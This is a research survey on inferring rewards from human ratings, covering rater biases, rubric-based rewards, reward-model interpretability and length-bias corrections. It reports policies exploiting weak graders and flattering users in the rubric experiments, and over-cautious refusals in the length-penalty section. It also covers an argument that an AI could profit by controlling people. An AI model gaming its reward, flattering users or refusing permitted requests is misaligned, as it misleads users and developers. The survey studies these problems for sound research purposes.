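| The demonstrator plans the same way in every task, and nothing else | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. With an optimal demonstrator, the learner that assumed only consistent planning predicted moves in new grids with 72.4% accuracy, compared with 63.6% for the learner that began with a near-optimal planner. But the reward inferred by the first learner earned only 2.6% of the maximum, compared with 88.5% for the second, so a developer who chose between them by predictive accuracy would have picked the learner with the worse reward.

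Learning the bias also had a drawback, because the neural network planned only approximately. When the researchers replaced it with an exact planner, the reward inferred from an optimal demonstrator earned 98.1% of the maximum, compared with 86.9% for the learner with known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their full results support this for the six demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner always did better. With noisy demonstrators, it did worse in five cases out of six and twice earned less than 9% of the maximum. The results therefore support learning the bias more strongly than Shah and colleagues' summary does, provided that the learner has known rewards or a sensible starting point.

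### When a bias is informative

A correctly modelled bias can even make preferences easier to infer. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated irrational planners by changing the standard equation for the value of an action, one part at a time. The changes produced short-sightedness, over-optimism, an illusion of control, loss aversion and other kinds of irrationality. In small random environments, every kind except loss aversion had at least one setting that revealed the reward better than perfect rationality did.

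In their driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever speed they preferred, so their driving revealed almost nothing about that preference. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead would try to overtake by going off the road if they cared enough about speed. When the learner was given the driver's planning distance, it assigned the true preference a typical probability of about 50% based on the three-step driver's behavior and 25% based on the seven-step driver's. Since there were four possible preferences, 25% is no better than guessing.

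Random error helps with ratings for a similar reason. A perfectly reliable, unbiased rater would always choose the short answer, whether the padded one was worse by 0.4 or by 4. If a noisy rater chooses the padded answer 40% of the time, the learner can infer both the direction and the size of the gap, as long as it knows how noisy the rater is.

The benefit disappears if the learner has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues treated systematically biased planners as merely noisy, the inferred rewards could be worse than the learner's guess before it saw any behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person might head for a small nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes noisy rationality will infer that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the larger one.

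An approximate model of the bias often beat the assumption of noisy rationality. In many cases it was enough to know the type of bias without its exact strength, and even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness worked better than assuming none. However, all of the behaviour was simulated, so the researchers knew which biases were present, and nobody knows that about a real rater.

### How wrong can the human model be?

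In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) showed that a small error in the model of the person can, in the worst case, cause a large error in the inferred reward. For tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, they proved that the squared error in the reward can exceed half its maximum even when the person differs from the learner's model by an arbitrarily small amount. The proof relies on a person who behaves oddly at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

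Their more hopeful result requires a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that making an option more rewarding never makes a person switch away from it. Under this condition,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL(true behaviour ‖ model's prediction)

where the model's prediction uses the true reward, and c measures how sharply the evidence distinguishes between rewards. Halving the error in the human model therefore halves the maximum error in the reward.

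The padded example shows that this guarantee is weaker than it sounds. A learner that ignores length bias would predict that raters choose the padded answer 40% of the time, but they choose it 55% of the time. The KL divergence between these two probabilities is only 0.045. For reward gaps between −0.4 and +0.2, c is about 0.21, so the formula allows an error in the gap of up to 0.65. The actual error is 0.6, which is within the limit but large enough to put the wrong answer first.

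Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. They collected demonstrations from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the pad's position. Its estimate improved steadily as the researchers moved its model of the player from near-perfect play towards the way these people played.

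This is encouraging evidence that better human models help, but the task had only one unknown, and the researchers knew where the pad was. The proofs also assume that the data would identify a single correct reward if the human model were right. They don't cover the case where nobody knows which human model is right and several fit equally well.

Later theoretical results are less encouraging. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that squared error is a poor measure of whether a reward is safe to optimise, because two numerically close rewards can rank every course of action in opposite orders. They use a distance that is zero only when two rewards produce the same ranking, and prove that no continuous model of behaviour, including noisy rationality, guarantees a nearly correct ranking if behaviour changes even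 slightly. In ratings, for example, a reward gap of +0.02 between two options means raters choose the first 50.5% of the time, and a gap of −0.02 means they choose it 49.5% of the time, so a shift of one percentage point in choices reverses the ranking.

Skalse and Abate also proved that a slightly wrong assumption about how much people discount the future, or about how actions change the world, can lead to an inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. These two results concern sequences of actions, so they don't apply directly to a single choice between two answers. In their analysis, a wrong β does no harm because it only rescales the reward. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β did harm inference, but their learner had limited data, while Skalse and Abate assume that the learner has data on the person's complete behaviour.

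These worst-case results don't show how often such errors happen with real people. Skalse and Abate recommend combining behavioural data with other sources and checking the learned reward carefully.

### What other information can separate them

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Armstrong and Mindermann's setting as one where the learner infers both the reward and the model of behaviour from a single stream of data. A second source of information can distinguish between combinations of reward and behaviour model that fit this data equally well.

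Answers whose correctness is known are one such source. Suppose raters compare a correct answer to a maths question with a longer, wrong one, and choose the wrong one more than half the time. If we assume they wanted the correct answer, something other than their preference must have swayed them. That assumption is normative, but few raters would dispute it. If we also knew that the padded answer was truly worth 0.4 less, we could calculate the bias from the 55% share by subtraction: 0.2 − (−0.4) = 0.6.

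Horter and colleagues' method for discounting suspicious ratings depends on questions with known answers, which they used to set it up. A developer who applies the resulting estimate of rater bias to questions without known answers, such as how to comfort a friend, has to assume that people have the same biases across tasks. Shah and colleagues call this assumption very strong, because people may use different rules of thumb in different areas.

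Controlled edits, like the counterfactual pairs researchers used to measure reward models' biases, provide a different kind of evidence. If two answers differ only in 200 tokens of filler and raters choose the longer one 55% of the time, the filler caused the preference. The edit doesn't show whether raters are wrong to have that preference. Showing that requires a further premise, such as that filler never improves an answer. The true gap between the longer and shorter answers is then zero or less, so the bias must be at least 0.2. Knowing how much raters dislike filler when they notice it would give the exact figure.

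Records of the rater's condition can help separate bias from preference when the bias comes and goes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes an audit that uses such records. Suppose 20% of ratings come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer. The share of all ratings that favour that kind of answer rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%, which gives it a reward advantage of about 0.12. At an optimisation strength of 12, that advantage multiplies the odds of such an answer by about four.

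Hiring more people under the same conditions might not make the average much more precise. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within each group correlate at 0.1. They provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

The audit would look for changes in the ratings that follow changes in working conditions. If the padded answer won 40% of the time early in a shift and 55% after several hours, a stable preference for length couldn't explain the difference. But datasets rarely include workload, breaks or what a rater saw earlier, and often lack reliable rater identities. The paper suggests substitutes, such as estimating session length from timestamps and counting the distressing prompts a rater has recently seen. A developer would also have to rule out changes in the topics, the instructions or the model that wrote the answers.

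Testing a reward model on ratings it hasn't seen would not reveal bias caused by strain if the same strained workforce produced those ratings. The proposal has no results yet. Most of the evidence that annotation work causes strain comes from content moderation rather than from comparing answers. The planned pilot would test measures of a model's emotional style, not whether strain changes ratings. Even if the ratings showed a clear pattern, someone would still have to decide whether a rested rater's judgment should count for more than a tired one's.

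### Overruling what raters said

If raters choose padded answers and a developer trains the policy to write short ones, the developer has overruled the raters. The developer could be accused of paternalism, of substituting their own taste for the raters' and calling the difference bias. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem makes this accusation harder to dismiss, because the developer can't prove from the ratings alone that the raters really wanted something else.

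Armstrong and Mindermann describe an extreme version, in which an AI system tries to maximise the reward it has inferred for someone and believes that the person pursues that reward imperfectly. If the system can control the person's behaviour, it can always gain by doing so, if only by making them pursue the same reward more efficiently. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't yet include mental integrity or self-determination, so nothing in it counts against taking control.

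One reply is that accepting every rating at face value isn't neutral either. It assumes that raters wanted whatever they picked, but a rater who overlooked a factual error almost certainly didn't want the error. Training a policy to produce more such errors would hardly respect the rater's wishes. Horter and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes want machines to follow the intention behind an instruction rather than its literal wording. Discounting a rating is also much milder than controlling a person, since a user who wants a longer answer can still ask for one.

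This reply is most convincing when raters would change their choice after seeing what they had missed. A developer can test that by pointing out the filler or the error and asking them to choose again. But people's accounts of their own values can depend on details as trivial as question order. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side. A developer who explains a supposed bias persuasively may therefore lead raters to a conclusion they would not have reached on their own.

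Standards of rationality also vary between cultures, so a correction that seems obvious to a developer in one country may look like a mistake to raters in another. A developer has good grounds to overrule a rater who missed a wrong date or a faulty calculation, but much weaker grounds when they disagree about warmth, bluntness or a moral question, where there may be no error.

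## Does a readable reward let people find and correct unwanted incentives?

A developer can't overrule raters about padding or flattery until someone notices that the reward favours it, and a single score doesn't show this. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues) describes preference-based rewards as opaque and prone to spurious correlations, and proposes checklists as an interpretable alternative. To test whether a reward is usefully interpretable, someone can identify an incentive by reading the reward, change that incentive, and check whether the trained policy changes as intended.

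### A reward made of criteria

A rubric-based reward is a weighted sum of scores on named criteria. An AI grader reads an answer and decides how well it meets each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts. In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe, each verdict is yes or no, and

reward = (weights of good criteria met + weights of bad criteria avoided) / total weight

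where the weights of bad criteria count as positive numbers. Here is an invented rubric for the short and padded answers:

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct answer | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains why it is correct | 3 | No | No |
| Contains filler | −2 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Anyone can see that the padded answer loses 0.2 for filler, and a developer can increase that penalty by changing one number. But OpenAI points out that developers check hand-written rubrics against only a small set of human preferences, whereas reward models learn from large numbers of them. Its ARGO method is meant to combine the benefits of both by searching for the rubric that agrees most often with an existing reward model.

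### From a constitution to 329 criteria

The most thorough test so far is in *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026). It starts from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a long document that explains how the company wants its models to behave. Claude Opus 4.7 divided the document into sections and turned each into criteria. Every criterion has a quotation from the constitution, a definition, a scale that describes each level, and notes for the grader. One criterion uses a scale from 0 to 2 to measure how far a clever argument moves the model towards breaking a rule that the constitution treats as absolute.

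Over several rounds of revision, the researchers split criteria that mixed two behaviours. They replaced a criterion for political balance with one for left-leaning arguments and one for right-leaning arguments, because a balanced answer may develop both sides or neither. They left out behaviours that a grader can't detect in a single answer, such as deliberate underperformance. The revisions produced 329 criteria, about 60% of which concern avoiding harm and being helpful.

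Many of the 329 criteria hardly ever distinguished between answers in the experiments, so Gaebler and colleagues used an active set of 89. This set contained every criterion they planned to adjust, and every criterion whose scores in at least one experiment varied at least as much as those of a yes-or-no criterion that applies 10% of the time.

The ratings came from the models they intended to train: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model read the whole constitution and chose the best of several answers to a prompt, then the best of those remaining, until it had ranked them all. It also scored each answer on the 89 criteria. The reward is

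r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈₉s₈₉

where each s is the answer's score on one criterion and each w is that criterion's weight. Fitting finds the weights that make the rankings most probable, on the assumption that an answer's chance of being picked next is proportional to exp(r). When two answers remain, this is the Bradley-Terry model with β set to 1.

In each experiment, the same model served as rater, grader and policy, and no human ratings went into the weights. Gemma's weights reflect what it preferred after reading the constitution, which may differ from what the constitution recommends.

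### A bonus for sycophancy

A grader can't recognise sycophancy from one answer, because a poem that the user loves may deserve the model's praise. Gaebler and colleagues therefore had the grader rewrite the prompt to remove the user's opinion while keeping the poem word for word. A fresh copy of the model answered the new prompt, and the grader compared this answer with the original. If the original was closer to what the user wanted to hear, it received a sycophancy score from 1 to 4, depending on how much closer. If it was further away, it received a score for "performative independence". Differences in tone, warmth and length did not count.

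The fit gave sycophancy a positive weight for Gemma, a weight close to zero for Qwen, and a negative weight for GPT-OSS. Gemma's rankings favoured sycophantic answers even though it had just been given a constitution that explicitly discourages them.

The researchers then subtracted a penalty for both sycophancy and performative independence from the reward. For each of 1,000 poems and maths solutions, they selected the answer with the highest revised reward, then trained the policy to imitate the selected answers. To test the policy, they asked it to rate the same piece of work out of five when the user claimed to like it and when they claimed to dislike it.

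Larger penalties substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models. The gap also shrank for written arguments, which were not in the training data. With the larger penalties, the gap was smaller than in the existing models tested for comparison, but it did not disappear. The researchers attribute the remaining gap partly to grading errors, since the reward will still favour a sycophantic answer that the grader has scored as independent, even if the penalty is huge.

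For this one behaviour, people could read an incentive, change it, and see the intended effect on the policy. The effect also appeared in the ratings, so it did not depend on the grader's opinion of what counts as sycophantic.

But the fitted weight was a poor guide to which models needed correcting. The penalty also helped Qwen and GPT-OSS, whose weights showed no clear bonus for sycophancy. A policy can inherit sycophancy from the model it was trained from. Each weight also measures only what its criterion adds when the other 88 scores stay the same. If sycophantic answers happen to score well on several other criteria, the total reward can favour them despite a negative weight on sycophancy.

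Other adjustments mostly worked as intended. Shifting weight from liberal to conservative arguments made answers more conservative, including on seven groups of topics the researchers had kept out of training. Adding weight to helpfulness made policies more helpful with dangerous requests and more harmful. The two adjustments had largely independent effects, although rewarding helpfulness made some of the most conservative policies more liberal.

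To guard against unintended bonuses in general, Gaebler and colleagues also tried letting the rankings determine only the size of each weight. They fixed the sign so that an undesirable behaviour could never raise the reward. They exempted the two political criteria because neither side's arguments are undesirable in themselves. The results were similar to those without the constraint.

### A bias with nowhere to go

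A rubric can also exclude a bias by having no criterion that could represent it. In another experiment by Gaebler and colleagues, a model recommended one of two occupations to a person. Women held at least 90% of the jobs in one and at most 10% in the other. The researchers varied only the name and pronouns in the person's description.

They then corrupted the preference labels. Whenever the preferred answer went against the gender stereotype, they reversed the label with probability q. At q = 0 the labels were unchanged, and at q = 1 every label favoured the stereotype.

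Neural reward models trained on these labels passed the bias on to policies, which recommended stereotypical jobs much more often as q increased. The bias also appeared in film recommendations, which were not part of the training. Policies trained with rubric-based rewards changed little on either task.

The rubric's discrimination criterion measures whether a person's gender changes the answer, but not which gender benefits, so no weight on it can favour stereotypical recommendations over unstereotypical ones. That bias could enter only through another criterion that correlated with stereotypes.

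The comparison may overstate the rubric's advantage. The neural reward models trained only on 400 hiring comparisons, while the rubric's weights were fit to 800 rankings, of which only 200 came from the hiring task. A rubric that can't represent a bias also can't represent a legitimate preference of the same form.

### Readable labels and faithful ones

A criterion is readable if people can understand its name and definition. It is faithful if its scores measure what the name describes. The original sycophancy criterion in Gaebler and colleagues' rubric was readable but not faithful, because it measured features such as praise. A policy trained to avoid those features might have learned to withhold deserved compliments while still changing its verdicts to suit the user. The researchers noticed the problem and replaced the criterion with the comparison described above.

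A criterion named "accuracy" has the same weakness, since it measures what looks accurate to the grader. A grader that can't check a date may judge it by how confidently the answer states it. A developer who then doubles the weight on accuracy will also double the reward for sounding confident. Human raters make similar mistakes. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers marked off-topic answers as less factually accurate.

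The grader's biases therefore enter the reward much as a rater's do, as *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Naming the criteria doesn't remove those biases or give them separate weights. In the invented rubric above, suppose the grader mistakes the padded answer's filler for an explanation. The padded answer gains three points out of ten, raising its reward from 0.5 to 0.8, above the short answer's 0.7. Someone reading the rubric couldn't detect this error, because the rubric itself has nothing wrong with it.

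Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often a policy benefits from such errors when it writes its own answers during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, they asked three of the strongest models available, from different companies, to check the criteria that the grader had just begun to count as met. The table shows the weighted share of these new credits that all three models rejected.

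| Grader used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Stronger | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The three checkers can be wrong too, but requiring them to be unanimous makes these figures conservative. The damage also appeared on HealthBench, an independent medical test. With the weak grader, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the grader's reward kept rising.

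In 36% of the grading errors, a criterion asked for several things and the grader accepted an answer that met only some of them. In another 35%, the grader credited something the answer only implied or left out. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or general relevance in place of the specific claim. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions. These proportions also hardly changed during training, so the policy seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more often instead of finding new ones.

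Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to detect the problem without expensive checkers. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. With the weak grader, the probabilities stopped converging midway through training, within 100 steps of when the checkers' scores peaked.

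### What the rubric leaves out

Better grading does not help with problems the rubric doesn't cover. Even with the stronger grader, Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Its gains came mostly on criteria that an answer meets by including something. Longer answers with more claims are more likely to meet such criteria and also to contain errors, though the evidence for this explanation is correlational.

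This matters for the results of Gaebler and colleagues, whose rubric was much broader but whose policies never searched for high-scoring answers themselves. The researchers prepared a fixed pool of answers to each prompt and used the reward only to choose among them. In the sycophancy experiment, for example, the pool held one answer for each rating from 1 to 5. A policy trained this way can't discover an unusual answer that fools the grader. Gaebler and colleagues say that their experiments don't show whether stronger optimisation would lead to reward hacking. They also warn that the rubric can't directly control any behaviour it omits, and that penalising one behaviour may push the policy towards an omitted one, which is known as bias substitution.

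*Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes a rubric harder to exploit by randomly dropping some of its criteria at each training step. All answers to the same prompt are scored with the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable. Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. A variant drops similar criteria together, because a near-duplicate left in the rubric could still reward the same exploit. Neither version can add criteria missing from the original rubric.

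### Looking for biases in the ratings

Several methods search existing ratings for biases that nobody has named. In constitutional AI, a written set of principles guides an AI model's judgments. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this process. A language model reads pairs of answers, sees which one the rater chose, and proposes principles that might explain each choice. The method merges similar principles, tests how well each one predicts the ratings, and keeps the best as a short constitution.

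To look for bias, they generated 400 principles from 1,000 ratings, picked out the suspicious ones by hand, and tested them on about 13,000 ratings. The table shows how often following a principle gave the same choice as the rater's, counting only pairs where the principle applied. AlpacaEval contains 648 comparisons by human raters.

| Choose the answer that… | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
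|---|---|---|---|
| is overly long | 52.2% | 57.1% | 57.7% |
| has a numbered list | 73.4% | 62.3% | 71.6% |
| puts neutrality before information | too few cases | 40.8% | 58.0% |

The preference for lists was the strongest of these, but it applied to only 12% of AlpacaEval's pairs and 18% of PRISM's. The length principle applied to at least 80% of pairs in every collection.

These are only correlations, because Findeis and colleagues did not change the answers to see whether raters' choices would change. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether raters used any of these principles, and that several different constitutions may fit the same ratings equally well. Their method did recover the known rules behind small artificial datasets.

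One of their experiments also shows that a constitution's effect depends on which model uses it. They reversed AlpacaEval's ratings and extracted constitutions from the reversed ratings. GPT-4o agreed with 66% of the reversed ratings when following these constitutions, compared with 27% without them. GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same constitutions, did no better than chance. A developer could therefore understand a principle correctly and still be wrong about the reward it produces.

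*Beyond Preferences* (2026) builds constitutions from people's stated reasons and values as well as their choices. Participants preferred these constitutions to those from the earlier method and considered them more coherent and morally grounded. This is evidence that people endorse the principles, but it doesn't show whether the principles explain the ratings.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to the differences between paired answers in seven collections of ratings. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that re-expresses data as a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each collection yielded 32 features, with about four active in a typical pair. A language model then described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how the feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred, with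 length held constant.

Unlike most methods, this one checks its descriptions of features. A second language model used each description to mark new pairs, and the researchers kept only descriptions whose marks correlated with the feature's actual activity. This check can show that a description fits its feature, but not that the feature influenced the rater. As further support, the features matched raters' own written explanations 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen features.

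Refusing a request had the largest effect in Chatbot Arena, lowering an answer's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of the refused requests were toxic, and the winning answers often contained unsafe material. Inverse Constitutional AI had missed this pattern. In Anthropic's ratings data, by contrast, raters preferred answers that declined violent or illegal requests, so a reward model trained on both datasets would receive contradictory signals about refusals.

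Movva and colleagues then reversed the labels on up to 1,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons where the anti-refusal feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench2 rose from 8.9%, far below the 25% expected by chance, to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other questions. This is strong evidence that those comparisons had led the original reward model to favour unsafe answers. It does not show that the voters were biased, since their votes may have reflected what they wanted.

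Even a faithful label can be easy to misread. Raters in Community Alignment were 34 points less likely to choose answers that emphasised sustainability, although 75% of them placed themselves at the political centre or on the left. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model might still learn to penalise the topic where it is relevant.

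### Explaining a finished reward model

Ratings can't reveal errors that the reward model itself introduces. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines the finished reward model. Its explainer, a language model, compares two scored answers and suggests why one scored higher. To test this, another model edits the answers. If the explanation is right, adding the suggested behaviour to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower that answer's score. The researchers trained the explainer to prefer suggestions that passed both tests.

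In one case, the problem was to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, and the correct answer was v = −1. One response was just v = 4, and the other showed steps leading to v = 24. Both were wrong, but the reward model gave the first a score of 2.4 and the second 4.8. The explainer suggested that the step-by-step layout was responsible for the difference. Adding steps to the short response raised its score by 1.3, and removing them from the long one lowered its score by 3.6.

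Most explanations do worse than this one. On the three reward models tested, the best explainers passed both tests 48%, 41% and 45% of the time, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of explanations would pass both. An explanation that sounds convincing is therefore more likely than not to fail at least one test, so it is worth running both each time.

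He and colleagues used 50 pairs of answers to identify six patterns that might allow reward hacking in one of the models, RM-Mistral-7B. Padding, polished language and assertive wording were familiar. The other three were repeating the user's details, adding loosely related topics, and quoting precise uncertainty ranges that make an answer seem well calibrated. A developer who had listed biases in advance might easily have missed these three.

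The researchers then added such patterns to losing answers and trained the reward models further on the modified data. The table compares their accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial tricks, with that of reward models given the same amount of ordinary preference data.

| Reward model | Before | After ordinary data | After targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
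| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

More than half of each improvement came from the extra data alone. The explanations added between 0.4 and 3 points, with the smallest gain for the Skywork model, which started with the fewest problems. On questions about sycophancy, that model's score fell from 79.5% to 77.1%. These tests all used fixed sets of answers, so they measure how the reward models' choices changed but not what a policy would learn from the corrected scores.

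## Does correcting a known bias remove the incentive to exploit raters?

Correcting a bias removes the reward for one feature, such as length. The reward model may still favour confidence, jargon or agreement, and a policy that no longer gains from length may rely more on those features. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that this shift usually goes unnoticed because developers test the corrected reward model on audit data, a fixed set of answers, but the policy then writes its own.

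### How removing one bias can strengthen another

Language models often hedge and qualify when they are unsure, which makes their answers longer. Length and stated confidence may therefore be negatively correlated in the answers of the model that training starts from. Suppose the correlation is −0.5, with both features standardised to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Suppose also that the reward is 0.5 × length + 0.5 × confidence. If the features follow a normal distribution, the best policy under the usual training objective shifts their averages by

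shift in averages = η × covariance matrix × reward weights

At η = 1, this gives:

| Reward weights | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on length, 0.5 on confidence | 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25 | −0.25 + 0.5 = +0.25 |
| 0 on length, 0.5 on confidence | −0.25 | +0.5 |

The correction makes answers shorter, as intended, but the drift in confidence doubles even though the reward for confidence has not changed. The length bonus had limited this drift by favouring hedged answers, which tend to be long.

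The result depends on the sign of the correlation between length and confidence. At +0.5, removing the length bonus would have reduced the shift in confidence from 0.75 to 0.5. A developer therefore needs to know how features are correlated in the starting model's answers.

Real correlations are not always easy to predict. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for model and post, so a length penalty might encourage endorsement. However, when the same models gave a separate one-word verdict on each post, the verdict had no reliable relationship with the length of their answers. The paper also cites Beigi and colleagues (2026), who found that a policy trained to exploit either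 wordiness or sycophancy showed more of both.

### A length penalty that made a policy less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether substitution happens in practice by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, against one of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward models. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from each score and ran each setting four times.

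They then tested the policies on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and asked them for the probability that each answer was right. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
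| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the correction a success. Confidence also became a worse guide to correctness. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. The policy's tendency to abandon correct answers when a user challenged them did not change significantly.

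Lamparth and colleagues conclude that optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence. Their experiment provides stronger evidence of the harm than of this explanation. Confidence rose by 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the new gap between them came from additional wrong answers. The researchers did not test whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence after the penalty, or whether the policy refused more questions.

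The larger penalty also did much more than cancel a bias. Ordinary training had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, and the smaller penalty had already made them shorter than they were originally. With that smaller penalty, the changes in confidence and accuracy were too small to distinguish clearly from chance. The size of the later drop is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for the final TriviaQA figure runs from 0.29 to 0.52. These results come from one policy, one reward model and one collection of prompts.

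Other studies offer some support. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) audited the same reward model and found ten features that it favoured and an AI judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and invented supporting details. A policy that could no longer gain reward from length would still have had many other ways to gain it. Miao and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of length penalty to three other language models, using a different reward model. Late in training, the policies began to refuse requests out of excessive caution, and the penalty did not discourage this. The paper gives examples of these refusals but does not measure them against a policy trained without the penalty.

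### When length was worth rewarding

A correction can also do harm without strengthening any other bias, if the feature it removes was useful. Lamparth and colleagues call this overcorrection. Their main example is *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025), which tested two ways of removing length bias. One balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the training data. The other scored length separately and discarded that score, as *ODIN* does. Both reduced the correlation between reward and length, but the resulting reward models predicted raters' choices less accurately. On prompts where raters had favoured the longer answer, the models' failure rate more than doubled.

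Bu and colleagues proposed keeping the length score and learning from each prompt how much it should count. A request for a detailed explanation can then keep its length bonus, while a request for a date loses it. As Lamparth and colleagues report, GPT-4o compared policies trained with each correction with a policy trained on an ordinary reward model, whose answers averaged 261 tokens:

| Correction | Wins | Losses | Average length (tokens) |
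|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced training data | 25% | 45% | 125 |
| Length score discarded | 28% | 31% | 206 |
| Length score weighted by prompt | 37% | 28% | 228 |

AI judges often favour longer answers, which may explain part of the first policy's heavy defeat. That preference can't explain the third policy's win, because its answers were shorter than its opponent's. Still, these results come from single runs with no estimate of uncertainty. A weight learned from ratings could also restore the raters' length bias along with their legitimate wish for detail, because the two can't be told apart from the ratings.

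A developer can find out whether a correction was too strong or removed something useful by applying it at several strengths between none and full. If a partial correction works better than none, the full correction was too strong and scaling it down will help. If every strength makes the policy worse, the feature probably carried information about quality, and the developer needs a different correction.

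### Corrections that work on average but not within prompts

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections for length bias. The post-hoc calibration of Huang and colleagues subtracts the average score at each length, and the linear correction of Fein and colleagues removes a direction from the reward model's internal state. A small language model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and five reward models picked the best, with and without each correction. The prompts were open-ended requests from AlpacaEval, a benchmark where an AI judge compares answers, and school maths problems from GSM8K, which have known solutions.

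On AlpacaEval, calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers to all prompts. But best-of-64 only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the correlation grew slightly stronger.

| | No correction | Calibration | Linear correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of correlation within AlpacaEval prompts | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.035 |
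| Strength of correlation within GSM8K prompts | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.007 |
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

*ODIN*'s penalty could miss a length bias within prompts because it also measured correlation across prompts. Calibration can create such a bias. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 tokens that both score 1, and another has answers of 300 and 400 tokens that both score 3. Length makes no difference within either prompt, but a line fitted to all four answers rises by 0.8 per 100 tokens. Subtracting that line removes the overall correlation between length and score, but it puts the longer answer to each prompt 0.8 below the shorter one.

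The damage was mostly small. Calibration reduced maths accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9% with the Allen Institute's reward model, but changed it by less than one point with the other four. On AlpacaEval, answers chosen with calibration won between 48.2% and 51.2% of comparisons with answers chosen without it. The linear correction improved AlpacaEval results for four of the five reward models but worsened them for the Allen Institute's, where the answers chosen with the correction won only 46.2% of comparisons.

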